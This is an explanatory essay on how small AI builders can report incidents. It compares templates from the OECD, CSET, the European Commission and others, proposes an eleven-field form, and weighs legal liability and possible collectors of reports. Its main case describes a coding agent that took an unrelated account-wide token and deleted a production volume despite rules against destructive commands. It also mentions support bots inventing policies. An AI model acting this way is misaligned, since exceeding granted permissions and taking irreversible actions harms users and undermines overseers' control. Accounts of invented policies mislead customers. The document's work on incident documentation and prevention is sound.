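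*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists nine components for a report. The list is for governments that want to require reports of both incidents and near misses. It covers harm in the most detail, with seven severity factors that include how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can undo it, and whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out of it.

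The European Commission has two templates. The first, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), is a draft for providers of high-risk systems. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, and at one point it uses "manufacturer" for the provider, so the Commission probably adapted it from a form for physical products. It has no field for an agent's tools, permissions or instructions. The second is for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the second template's nine items, seven of which belong in the first report.

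Sidhu and colleagues propose a template of their own, based on five principles:

- **Iterative:** the reporter labels each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared ID links them.
- **Pragmatic:** the first report covers only what the reporter can reasonably supply.
- **Epistemically transparent:** the reporter marks information as known, estimated or unknown.
- **Unambiguous:** each question is precise and suggests what to consider.
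- **Analysable:** computers can read the report, so researchers can add finer categories later.

The table compares the five lists.

| | OECD (Perset and colleagues) | CSET (Dixon and Frase) | European Commission, high-risk systems | Commission, general-purpose models (from act legal) | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Policymakers and national authorities; anyone may report | Governments that design mandatory reporting | System providers reporting to a national regulator | Model providers reporting to the AI Office | Developers, deployers, users and others reporting to an outside body |
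| Time | First known date (optional) | Start, end and duration of harm | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start and end, approximate if necessary | Start, detection and end |
| System | Name and version (optional); task; autonomy | Documents describing the system, model and training data | EU database number, name, model, serial number, software version | Model, and evidence of its involvement | Model name and version; intended and actual use; autonomy; external tools |
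| Cause | Six kinds of link to the incident; optional questions on training data and model | Technical and other factors | Likely cause first, root cause at the end | Chain of events first, root cause later | Suspected factors, from a list and in free text |
| Harm | Type and severity; numbers optional | Type and seven severity factors | Type; estimated number of users affected | The harm and who suffered it | Type; users and non-users affected; economic damage |
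| Remedy | Actions taken (optional) | Incident response | Corrective and preventive actions | The provider's response, and advice to authorities | No field for the repair |

Small differences in a question's wording can change the answer. In its high-risk template, the Commission asks only how many users the incident affected. At PocketOS, this count would leave out the people waiting at rental counters, who were customers of the software's users. Sidhu and colleagues ask about users and non-users separately.

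The end date is also ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't define it, so it could mean when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. In the PocketOS case, the end could be when the deletion finished after nine seconds, when the data came back on the Sunday, or when the rental firms finished correcting their bookings, which may have taken longer. Sidhu and colleagues settle on the date when the system worked normally again, which is clear but gives little indication of when the customers recovered.

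### How much to explain on the first day

The main disagreement is about when to report causes in detail. The Commission asks for little at first and expects a proper analysis later. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD and CSET try to record causes in detailed categories from the start.

The two sides differ less than they seem to. The OECD requires the reporter to say how the AI system relates to the incident, but its more detailed questions about causes are optional. Dixon and Frase accept that some facts emerge only later, and they want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. They would also make every field optional in voluntary reports. On the other side, the Commission expects providers of general-purpose models to describe the chain of events in their first report.

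Still, a team of five has to choose how much to explain on the first day, and the PocketOS incident shows why waiting can be wise. On the Saturday, Crane had good reason to believe that the backups were gone, but a severity rating from that morning would have been out of date by Sunday night. He might also have selected "direct cause" from the OECD's list of links, while Railway might have preferred "human error", which covers an operator's incorrect configuration. The OECD allows both answers at once, but neither company could have justified its choice well on the first day. In a team that small, the people who write the report are also repairing the product and answering customers.

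On the other hand, a small company that publishes voluntarily may never write the second report, because it has no regulator expecting one, unlike a provider that files under the AI Act. AI companies rarely add a postmortem to the incidents on their status pages, as Chu and colleagues found, though many of those incidents were probably minor. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless an investigation follows. A list of categories can at least remind an engineer to consider the host or the permissions as well as the model.

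A builder can get most of the benefit of both approaches by treating evidence and explanations differently. It should save its evidence on the first day, even if it doesn't publish any of it yet, because evidence disappears. According to act legal, this is why the Commission wants model providers to record information continuously, before any incident occurs. Explanations usually improve with time, so the builder can list suspected causes without choosing between them.

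The technical documents CSET asks for are less practical for a small builder. Dixon and Frase want companies to submit a system card, a model card and a datasheet, which describe the system, the model and the training data. A builder can describe its own system, but for a rented model it can usually only link to what the model provider has published.

### A short report for a small builder

The eleven fields below are this reference's own synthesis of the five lists and of practices from software and aviation. No regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether builders would fill them in.

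| Field | Why it belongs in the report | Source practice |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Readers can judge the damage, and people who aren't customers may need help | Sidhu and colleagues count users and non-users separately |
| Timeline | Customers can check their own records for the right period | The European Commission separates the incident from its detection |
| Exact model and version | Other builders can tell whether they use the same one | Sidhu and colleagues make both mandatory |
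| Tools and permissions | They limit how much damage an agent can do | Sidhu and colleagues ask about tools; Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how the agent got access |
| Instructions given | Readers can tell whether the system ignored its instructions or followed bad ones | The Commission asks model providers for the inputs behind a harmful output, according to act legal |
| What the system did | The description stays useful even if the explanation proves wrong | Sidhu and colleagues ask for observable behaviour only; Perset and colleagues add steps to reproduce it |
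| Safeguards that failed | Other builders may rely on the same safeguards | Dixon and Frase ask which safeguards already existed |
| Contributing factors | Different companies may each be able to fix one | Nash prefers this term to "root cause"; Sidhu and colleagues provide a checklist |
| Repair | Customers can check it, and other builders can copy it | The European Commission asks for corrective and preventive actions; Google wants them to be verifiable |
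| Notices sent to suppliers | Readers can see which companies know about the problem | None of the five lists; NASA's aviation alerts are the nearest practice |
| Open questions | Nobody mistakes a gap for a finding | The European Commission asks what further investigation the provider plans |

The entries on the model, permissions and instructions matter most to other builders and are the ones an ordinary software postmortem is most likely to lack. The model entry should also include the platform, the settings and the version of any agent software. The permissions entry should cover both what a credential allowed the agent to do and what the builder wanted it to do, which were very different at PocketOS.

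Notices to suppliers are missing from all five lists, probably because the lists were written with reports to an authority in mind. The Commission asks whether the company has already reported the incident under another law, but not whether it has told the model provider or the host. A builder can list each supplier, the date it wrote to them and whether they replied. If three builders publish reports in which the same model provider hasn't replied, readers can see a pattern that a single report couldn't show.

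### Known, estimated or unknown

In their template, Sidhu and colleagues apply their three marks only to dates, numbers of people and economic damage. A builder should mark every entry this way, especially the causes, because a confident guess about them can do the most harm.

"Known" should mean that the builder has a record it could show someone, such as a log line. "Estimated" covers anything the builder has inferred, and the entry should give the basis. For example, "about 40 customers, from a sample of 400 conversations" is more useful than "about 40 customers". An entry marked "unknown" should name whoever could find out.

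Under this rule, a cause that rests only on the agent's own explanation is at best estimated.

### The first notice and the final report

The builder should use the first notice to tell customers what they need to know to protect themselves, and to tell everyone else that more information will follow. The notice needs to cover only who was affected, the dates known so far, the model involved, what the system did, the main open questions and what customers should do now. The European Commission also asks for the expected date of the next report, which is worth including so that readers can hold the company to it.

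For an invented shop, the whole notice might read:

> On 3 March our support assistant told some customers that they had 14 days to ask for a refund. The correct period is 30 days (known). We think that about 20 people received the wrong answer (estimated, from a search of our logs). The assistant uses Model X, version 2.1 (known). We don't yet know why it gave this answer (unknown; we have asked the model's provider). If we refused you a refund, please write to us and we will pay it. We will publish our next update on 10 March.

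A builder could write this within an hour or two of finding the problem. It makes no claim about the cause, so later findings are unlikely to contradict it. It does admit a mistake, which may have legal consequences.

The final report covers all eleven fields and should clearly identify any errors in the first notice. The builder can also conclude that the AI didn't cause the incident. The Commission's high-risk template provides for this kind of result, with an option for a final report on an incident that turned out not to be reportable and a space for the reasons. A builder that first suspected the model and then found a bug in its own code should publish that finding, so that other builders don't waste time testing the model.

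The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a starting point for the deadline, since it gives model providers 60 days after they resolve a serious incident. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. A small developer could use the same 60 days, but it should send its questions to the model provider in the first week, before the provider deletes its logs.

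Under the code, model providers may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This makes sense for a chatbot that keeps inventing policies, because one report with a count of 20 cases is easier to write than 20 reports.

Each document also needs a label showing whether it is an initial, intermediate or final report. The Commission's template for general-purpose models has no field for this, which act legal notes with some surprise. Without a label, a reader who finds a first notice a year later could mistake it for the company's final report.

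### The form filled in for PocketOS

The table below applies the eleven fields to the PocketOS deletion, using the accounts from Crane, Railway and the press. The marks are based on what an outsider can say, so the companies could give fuller answers. The last column lists the unknowns and who could resolve them.

| Field | Entry and mark | Still unknown, and who could fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | PocketOS, the rental firms that use it, and people collecting cars (known) | How many of each: PocketOS and the rental firms |
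| Timeline | Deletion on Friday 24 April 2026; Crane alerts Railway within ten minutes; data back on the Sunday (known) | When the rental firms were working normally again: PocketOS |
| Exact model and version | Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor (known) | Cursor's version and the model's settings: PocketOS or Anysphere |
| Tools and permissions | The agent could run commands and read a long-lived Railway token with access to the whole account (known) | What other credentials the agent could read: PocketOS |
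| Instructions given | A routine task in staging, with rules against destructive commands (estimated, from Crane's account) | Full text of the task: PocketOS. Full text of Cursor's instructions: Anysphere |
| What the system did | Found the token in an unrelated file and sent one `volumeDelete` request (known) | How often it does this in repeated runs: Anysphere or Anthropic |
| Safeguards that failed | The written rules did not stop the agent, and Railway's API had no delay (known) | Whether Cursor had a check on such commands, and why it didn't work: Anysphere |
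| Contributing factors | A broad token in a readable file, and instant deletion (known). No recent copy elsewhere, and a guess that only staging was at risk (estimated) | Why the model chose deletion: Anthropic, or possibly nobody |
| Repair | Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups (known) | Changes at PocketOS, Anysphere and Anthropic: each company |
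| Notices sent to suppliers | Railway, through X (known) | Whether PocketOS also wrote to Anysphere and Anthropic: PocketOS |
| Open questions | Did the request damage the backups or only hide them? | Railway |

All eleven rows have gaps, but PocketOS could at least partly fill seven of them from its own records. So a builder can't blame its suppliers for most of what is missing from a report. The gaps that only Anysphere and Anthropic can fill are fewer, but they matter more to other users of the same agent because they concern how often it behaves this way and why nothing stopped it.

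Even with the gaps, the form is useful. Another builder who reads it could look for powerful tokens in files that an agent can open, find out whether their own host deletes data immediately, and keep a recent backup with a different company, all without an explanation of the model's behaviour.

The high-risk template would be less useful to these readers. PocketOS would have had to give the product's name and software version, and could have left the serial number blank. But the report would have mentioned the token only if someone had thought to include it in the general description.

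The repair row also shows why Google's rule about verifiable actions is useful. Anyone with a Railway account can delete a test volume through the API and see whether they can get it back. Abdelwahab also promises that Railway will review how users choose a token's level of access. That could matter more in the long run, but he gives no date or description of the change, so nobody can tell from his post whether Railway has made it. In the form, the promise belongs under open questions until Railway can show a specific change.

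### What to leave out

Abdelwahab's post is also a good example of redaction. He prints the command that deleted the volume, but replaces the token with a placeholder and shortens the volume's ID. Readers can still see which operation caused the damage, so they lose nothing they need. He also leaves out the names of the customer, the coding tool and the model. Withholding the customer's name is considerate, although Crane had already gone public, but without the names of the tool and model, the post is less useful to other people who run the same combination.

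Few formal rules cover what a public post-incident report should contain. The European Commission's code of practice lets model providers remove details from published summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports to keep safety measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. That rule doesn't cover incident reports, but a builder can adapt it by removing a detail only if publishing it would cause a specific harm beyond embarrassment.

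**Personal data.** Prompts and logs often contain names, addresses or medical details. Removing the names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that someone had tried to anonymise. It is safer not to publish real conversations. The builder can instead invent a conversation, check that it triggers the same failure, and tell readers it is a reconstruction. If it doesn't trigger the failure, the builder can describe the original conversation without quoting it. The report can identify employees by role, as GitLab's postmortem does.

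**Unpatched weaknesses.** If an attacker could exploit the problem, the builder should tell the supplier privately first and withhold the exact steps for exploiting it until a fix is available. Security researchers already do this. The builder can still warn people that the weakness exists and tell them how to protect themselves. Crane tried to reach Railway before he published his account on the Saturday, but the company's API was probably still deleting volumes immediately when he published.

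This reason for delay is much weaker when no attacker is involved. A model that sometimes invents refund terms will do so whether or not anyone writes about it, and the provider may not have a fix for months. Delaying the report mostly keeps other developers from checking their own products.

To protect a client's identity, a builder should describe the kind of data and the kind of damage rather than the client, and let the client read the draft. If the builder has only three clients, a phrase like "a logistics company in Rotterdam" identifies one of them. If the client refuses to let even the general description be published, the builder can send the technical facts to the model provider and publish only the part that concerns the model.

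If the builder removes an entry, the report should say "known, withheld" and give a short reason, because readers can't tell whether a blank means the fact was withheld or is unknown. The builder should keep an unredacted copy in case an investigator or customer needs it later. Companies that sign the Commission's code keep their incident records for at least five years, but privacy law may require a small builder to delete some personal data sooner.

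### The cost in hours

None of the five lists includes an estimate of how long it takes to complete, so a builder has to make its own. Suppose a first notice takes one hour and a final report takes two people a full day, or 16 hours in total. Four incidents a year would then take 68 hours, which is 0.8% of the working time of a five-person team if each person works 1,700 hours a year. These figures are guesses, and they cover only the writing. An investigation with hundreds of repeated runs could easily take longer than the writing.

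The main difficulty is that the hours fall in a week when the team has none to spare, which the yearly average also doesn't show. A builder can reduce the load by deciding in advance, as Google's teams do, which events need a final report. For a near miss, the builder could publish a first notice and add one line about the repair. Some entries can also come straight from the activity log, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

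A team with only an hour to write the report should record the model and version, the system's permissions, what the system did and what has changed since. Another developer can act on that information the same day, and the team can add an analysis of causes later.

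## What does a small builder risk by publishing?

A report detailed enough to help other developers can also help someone sue the builder. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks this is why companies keep their incidents to themselves. He founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and share the data, but after eight years they mostly haven't.

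A person who sues for damages has to prove harm, and a company's incident records describe harm and often its cause. The company may have to hand those records over, so the companies that understand AI failures best have the most reason not to write them down. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

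McGregor advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, without adding to the company's liability. After Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, for example, the requirement might have been that the bot quote only published policies. The engineers would then have a rule to follow without any document describing the misled customers. McGregor admits that this takes careful design, which he is working on with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

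### What a lawsuit can bring out

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, covers emails and chat messages as well as formal reports. Two rules exempt some documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and can extend to an expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

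Neither rule lets a builder withhold the underlying facts. For example, if its AI invents a refund policy, a builder can usually withhold its lawyer's analysis of the incident, but not the conversation logs.

Companies that suffer data breaches have tried to bring their investigators' reports under these rules, and judges have often refused. In the best-known case, Capital One's 2019 breach was investigated by Mandiant, a security firm the bank had retained since 2015, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). In May 2020 a court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the people suing it, and a second judge upheld the order in June. The main reason was that Mandiant would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident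 Response Report* (2020) records Capital One's objection that companies would have to choose between an investigator who knew their systems and a confidential report.

Courts later issued similar orders against the hacked law firm Clark Hill and a convenience store chain. McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins* describes another case in which lawyers had requested the report, but the judge found no legal advice in it and ordered the company to hand it over.

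Courts have also let companies keep internal investigations confidential. In 2015, Target kept material from one investigation confidential because it had run a separate, ordinary investigation at the same time. In October 2025, a federal appeals court protected two internal investigations at the energy company FirstEnergy. The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) argues that the ruling should also help companies after data breaches, if legal risk prompted the investigation and lawyers really led it. The article's writers defend companies in such cases. Courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow the ruling.

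According to Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), judges are more likely to keep a report confidential if outside lawyers hire the investigator, the company pays from its legal budget, few people see the result and it recommends no repairs. Google gives almost the opposite advice on postmortems, which its engineers share widely and use to list repairs. A two-person company is also unlikely to have a legal budget or enough people to run two investigations.

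Publishing part of an investigation can expose the rest. In a 2023 case described in The Legal Intelligencer, a company gave a short version of its forensic analysis to outsiders who might sue it. The court ruled that this ended the full report's legal protection, because the short version revealed the investigation's goals, methods and findings. The article suggests writing a separate summary that contains only facts.

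American law gives repairs more protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a repair made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place to avoid looking guilty. But the rule only limits what a jury may hear, so the other side can still demand evidence of the repair in discovery. Courts have often applied the rule to the repair but not to the investigation behind it. It also covers only repairs made after the injury. If a builder reports a fault in March and the same fault harms someone in May, that person can use the March report to show that the builder knew about it.

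### Recent orders against OpenAI

Judges have ordered AI companies to produce their records. In October 2025 one ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails, most of which didn't qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In January 2026 a court upheld orders for 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. An order for 88 million more logs followed in March. But a judge overturned an order to reveal OpenAI's messages with its lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026).

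All four orders came from copyright litigation, so they don't settle whether a report on an AI incident can stay confidential. But they suggest that someone who sues a builder could demand its activity logs. If the builder deletes those logs once it expects a lawsuit, a court can penalise it for destroying evidence.

A founder who asks a chatbot to help analyse an incident may create more evidence. Wallace and Burnett warn in *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem* that these conversations may be open to discovery, and that courts have disagreed on the question. Burnett runs a company that sells incident management software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but being careful about what to share with a chatbot takes little effort.

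### Who benefits from McGregor's advice?

If the advice works, it makes the firm's own products safer, but other builders learn nothing because the firm shares neither the incident nor the requirement with them.

Fear of liability may even keep a firm from recording lessons for its own use. Lawyers already direct much of the response to cyberattacks, and *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews to examine the effects. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed normally told investigators not to write a final report, and several also kept recommendations out of writing. One explained that a client might carry out three of nine recommendations, then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented.

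Investigators said that without a report, companies couldn't check their progress later, and technical staff found it harder to argue for money. One lawyer commissioned full reports only when the incident had affected nobody, so the incidents people could learn the most from are the least documented.

These are opinions, not measurements of security, and many of the lawyers believed that spoken advice worked just as well. McGregor's plan is also better for engineers than the practices Schwarcz and colleagues found, because it is meant to pass the lesson on. But it depends on an in-house lawyer, and a five-person company rarely has one. A dated engineering ticket about invented policies may also be an ordinary business record, which a court can order the company to produce.

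McGregor offers the advice as a concession to the current legal climate and still wants blameless reporting across the industry. A builder could go a little further and publish the requirement without describing the incident behind it. For example, "Agents must not be able to read credentials that can delete production data" is useful to anyone, though it omits how often agents read such credentials and what damage follows.

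### Customers, suppliers and insurers

Crane wrote in his post that PocketOS had stored the token and that its latest recoverable backup was three months old. A rental firm that wanted to sue PocketOS could quote both statements. The post also attracted mockery. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* called the story an "absolute trainwreck".

It is harder to say whether reports drive customers away. Cursor's users were already cancelling before Anysphere explained the false policy, so the incident itself caused at least some of the losses. Still, a builder that publishes reports may look less safe than a competitor that doesn't.

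Contracts can limit what a builder says. Many business agreements include confidentiality clauses, and some prohibit one company from disparaging the other. A builder should read its own agreements before quoting a provider's support replies or describing technical details the provider hasn't published.

Insurance can also limit what a builder publishes. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that a company with cyber insurance typically starts by calling a hotline, usually run by a law firm, and then hires investigators from the insurer's approved list. The lawyer in charge may well discourage a written report. Liability policies also commonly require the insurer's consent before the policyholder makes a payment or accepts an obligation, unless the policyholder bears the cost. A public promise to refund everyone who got a wrong answer could break that condition, so it is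 safer for the builder to call the insurer first or be ready to pay the refunds itself.

Legal review is an expense on top of the hours spent writing. Some of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed in 2022 charged about $500 an hour, and others about $1,500. At the lower rate, two hours of review for each of four final reports a year would cost $4,000.

Lawsuits may be less likely than lawyers' caution suggests. Woods and colleagues cite research showing that few cyber incidents lead to litigation, and that many of those cases settle before discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the danger because their business depends on it. But this evidence concerns data breaches, and a death that a chatbot contributed to is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit. A builder whose product has injured someone or caused a large loss should see a lawyer before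 publishing. If the product gave twenty wrong answers about refunds, the customers already have the evidence in their inboxes, and an apology with a refund will probably cost less than legal advice.

### What a builder may gain

PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion, and Railway changed its API within days of Crane's post. The timing doesn't prove that publicity caused either. Railway already had a copy of the data, and a private message to the right engineer might have worked just as well.

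A later request to Railway is a reason for caution. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer called docrocket-mad reported losing the bookings and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. Railway said no because its safeguards cover deleted volumes, and here a command inside the database had erased the contents of an intact volume. PocketOS was therefore lucky in the kind of deletion it suffered, whatever its post achieved. The customer also complained that Railway's post had arguably made its protection sound broader than it was.

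In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argues that a company that reports incidents and acts on the lessons can show in court that it behaved reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks reporting could invite lawsuits. Both could be right, depending on whether the company makes the fixes it lists in its reports.

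### Hospitals that admit errors and pay

Hospitals offer better evidence on whether candour leads to lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it judged its care to be at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the programme was fully running. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. But the study had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study.

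A 2018 study by Kachalia and others found a more modest but more reliable result than Michigan's. It compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar hospitals that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes didn't change significantly, and liability didn't get worse at any of them.

The hospitals told the injured patient, not the public, and they could afford to pay compensation. Neither study separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the money. The results therefore support telling affected customers what happened and compensating them, but are weak evidence about publishing a report. Patients can get answers and money without suing, though the hospital judges its own fault and a patient without a lawyer may accept too little.

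### Four ways to lower the risk

| Remedy | Effect for the builder | Cost to injured people |
|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege for incident analysis | It can write a frank internal postmortem, but gets no protection for what it publishes | They lose what may be the best account of why the harm happened |
| Safe harbour, which shields those who report from some penalties or claims | An honest report has fewer consequences | They may lose a claim, or proof that the builder knew of the danger |
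| Anonymous filing | It can warn other builders without naming itself | They may never learn that a report concerns their case |
| A reporting duty for all competitors | Silent rivals no longer look safer | Little, if they can read the reports |

Hospitals that work with Patient Safety Organizations already have a privilege of this kind. Cybersecurity work has no privilege of its own, and Kosseff (2016) wanted to create one. Woods and colleagues warn that such a privilege would make it harder for consumers to seek damages from companies that mishandled their data. Schwarcz and colleagues would therefore protect a company's analysis of an attack but require the company to publish a standard set of facts about it.

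A safe harbour seems least harmful for near misses, since nobody has been hurt yet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or credit with regulators for firms that disclose them. But if the same flaw later injures someone, the safe harbour could stop that person from using the earlier disclosure against the firm.

A builder who files anonymously avoids most of the legal and commercial risk, as pilots do when they report to NASA. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends anonymous filing for a government AI database. But an anonymous report doesn't warn the builder's own customers.

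A common duty to report deals best with the competitive problem, and it needn't involve punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU aviation regulation that makes reporting mandatory, but de-identifies the reports and doesn't punish the people who make them. Small builders might still fall outside such a duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a system in which reporting is mandatory for model developers and voluntary for downstream users.

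For small builders, the proposal from Schwarcz and colleagues is the most promising of these because it separates facts from analysis. The model version, the permissions and what the system did would be public, so customers could use these facts in a claim and other builders could check their own products. The engineers' frank discussion of why they missed the danger would stay private. No law yet provides this arrangement for AI builders, but they can publish the same facts voluntarily.

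## Who should collect and aggregate the reports?

A builder is more likely to report an incident if it trusts the recipient. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- its goal, which is either to learn how to prevent harm or to hold someone responsible for it;
- who submits the reports and who receives them;
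- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- how far a risk must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or required by law;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what happens next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or penalising it.

Whether a reporting system is meant to learn from incidents or to assign blame affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, and found that systems designed to do both are rare. Companies volunteer less information to an agency that can fine them. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it makes it hard to follow up and establish who was responsible. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems.

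Developers have no legal duty to report most failures in small AI products, so a collector has to rely on developers to report voluntarily. A neutral host helps but doesn't guarantee reports. Only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined NASA's confidential reporting system for railways, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Seven possible collectors

The table compares seven candidates on five tests: whether builders would trust them, whether they can offer legal protection, what technical evidence they can get, whether they reach small firms, and what the public would learn.

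| Collector | Trust | Legal protection | Technical evidence | Reach to small firms | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent database | Can't punish anyone | None | Whatever people submit or publish | Open to all, but relies on news | Detailed records |
| Non-regulatory agency, such as NIST | Can't fine anyone | Needs legislation | Voluntary | Untested | Probably a database |
| Regulator | Low for voluntary reports | Can waive its own penalties | Can often demand it | Firms the law covers | Varies |
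| Model provider | Controls the builder's account | Only what the contract gives | Best for its own model | All its customers | Provider decides |
| Frontier Model Forum | Built for its members | An agreement among members | Members' own findings | None | Little |
| Sector body | Often established | Sometimes strong, as in medicine | Good on the harm, weak on the model | One industry | Varies |
| OECD | Can't punish anyone | None | Mostly news | Indirect | Searchable database |

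**An independent database** can publish reports that embarrass companies and governments. Computer security offers an encouraging precedent. After the Morris worm, an early internet attack, disrupted military and university computers in 1988, the US government and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate the response to such threats. Gailmard and colleagues credit the centre with helping to handle thousands of software vulnerabilities. But it had government money and worked with the companies concerned, support that today's AI databases lack. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

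**NIST**, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards and has no power to punish companies. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto argues that NIST is the natural host for the database. It already runs the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software security flaws, and has a consortium of nearly 300 organisations working on AI safety. Robusto would let reporters reveal their identity only to the database's staff, but he wants Congress to set up the system because a firm guarantee of confidentiality needs legislation. Funding is another weakness, as NIST's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

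**A regulator** can demand answers. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. Companies also looked for ways around the rules, and where a law exempted encrypted data, some didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A regulator may also not want to invite reports that make its own oversight look poor.

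**Model providers** are the easiest recipients for builders to find. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the seller or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A chatbot's users will probably likewise complain to the builder, and the builder to the model provider. The provider can then compare reports from many apps that use the same model. But it has a conflict of interest, because a high count makes its model look unreliable and it decides how much to publish. It also can't see whether a competitor's model has the same fault.

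**The Frontier Model Forum** is an industry body with six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains how the Forum protects trade secrets and complies with competition law. The paper reports that the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but doesn't describe any.

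The brief distinguishes this continuing exchange from emergency response and from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a public authority. It recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and less severe events. Builders see many of these first, but the brief doesn't mention builders. The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies, explore sharing with governments and distribute safety tools more widely. A five-person company might therefore receive a tool from the Forum, but it has no way to send the Forum a report.

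**Sector bodies** understand the harm best. A health organisation can tell whether a wrong dose was dangerous, and it may already have legal protection for reports. Gailmard and colleagues would route AI failures through such systems where they exist, with medical device failures going to the FDA and aviation incidents to NASA. However, a shop's chatbot has no obvious sector body, and a clinic and a bank affected by the same fault would report it to different organisations, which may never share the information.

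**The OECD** can connect countries. According to McGregor, its reporting framework has already prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. In nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the international one, so that national staff can filter the reports first. The OECD would probably also be more useful for comparing different countries' reports than for answering emails from small developers.

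### A national database for flaws

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would have NIST collect reports. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it as H.R. 9333 on 18 June. According to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, the committee adopted a replacement text by voice vote and sent the bill to the full House.

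The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) directs NIST to run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, including a national database. NIST could build a new database, adapt an existing one, or have a university or research institution run it. The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw counts even if nobody intended or suffered harm, so a chatbot's tendency to invent refund terms could qualify.

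The bill does much less about incidents. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and others to consider a voluntary process for tracking them and whether tracking would be worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress on its progress. In the PocketOS case, someone could report to the flaw database that the agent tends to delete things on a guess, but they might have nowhere to report the deletion itself.

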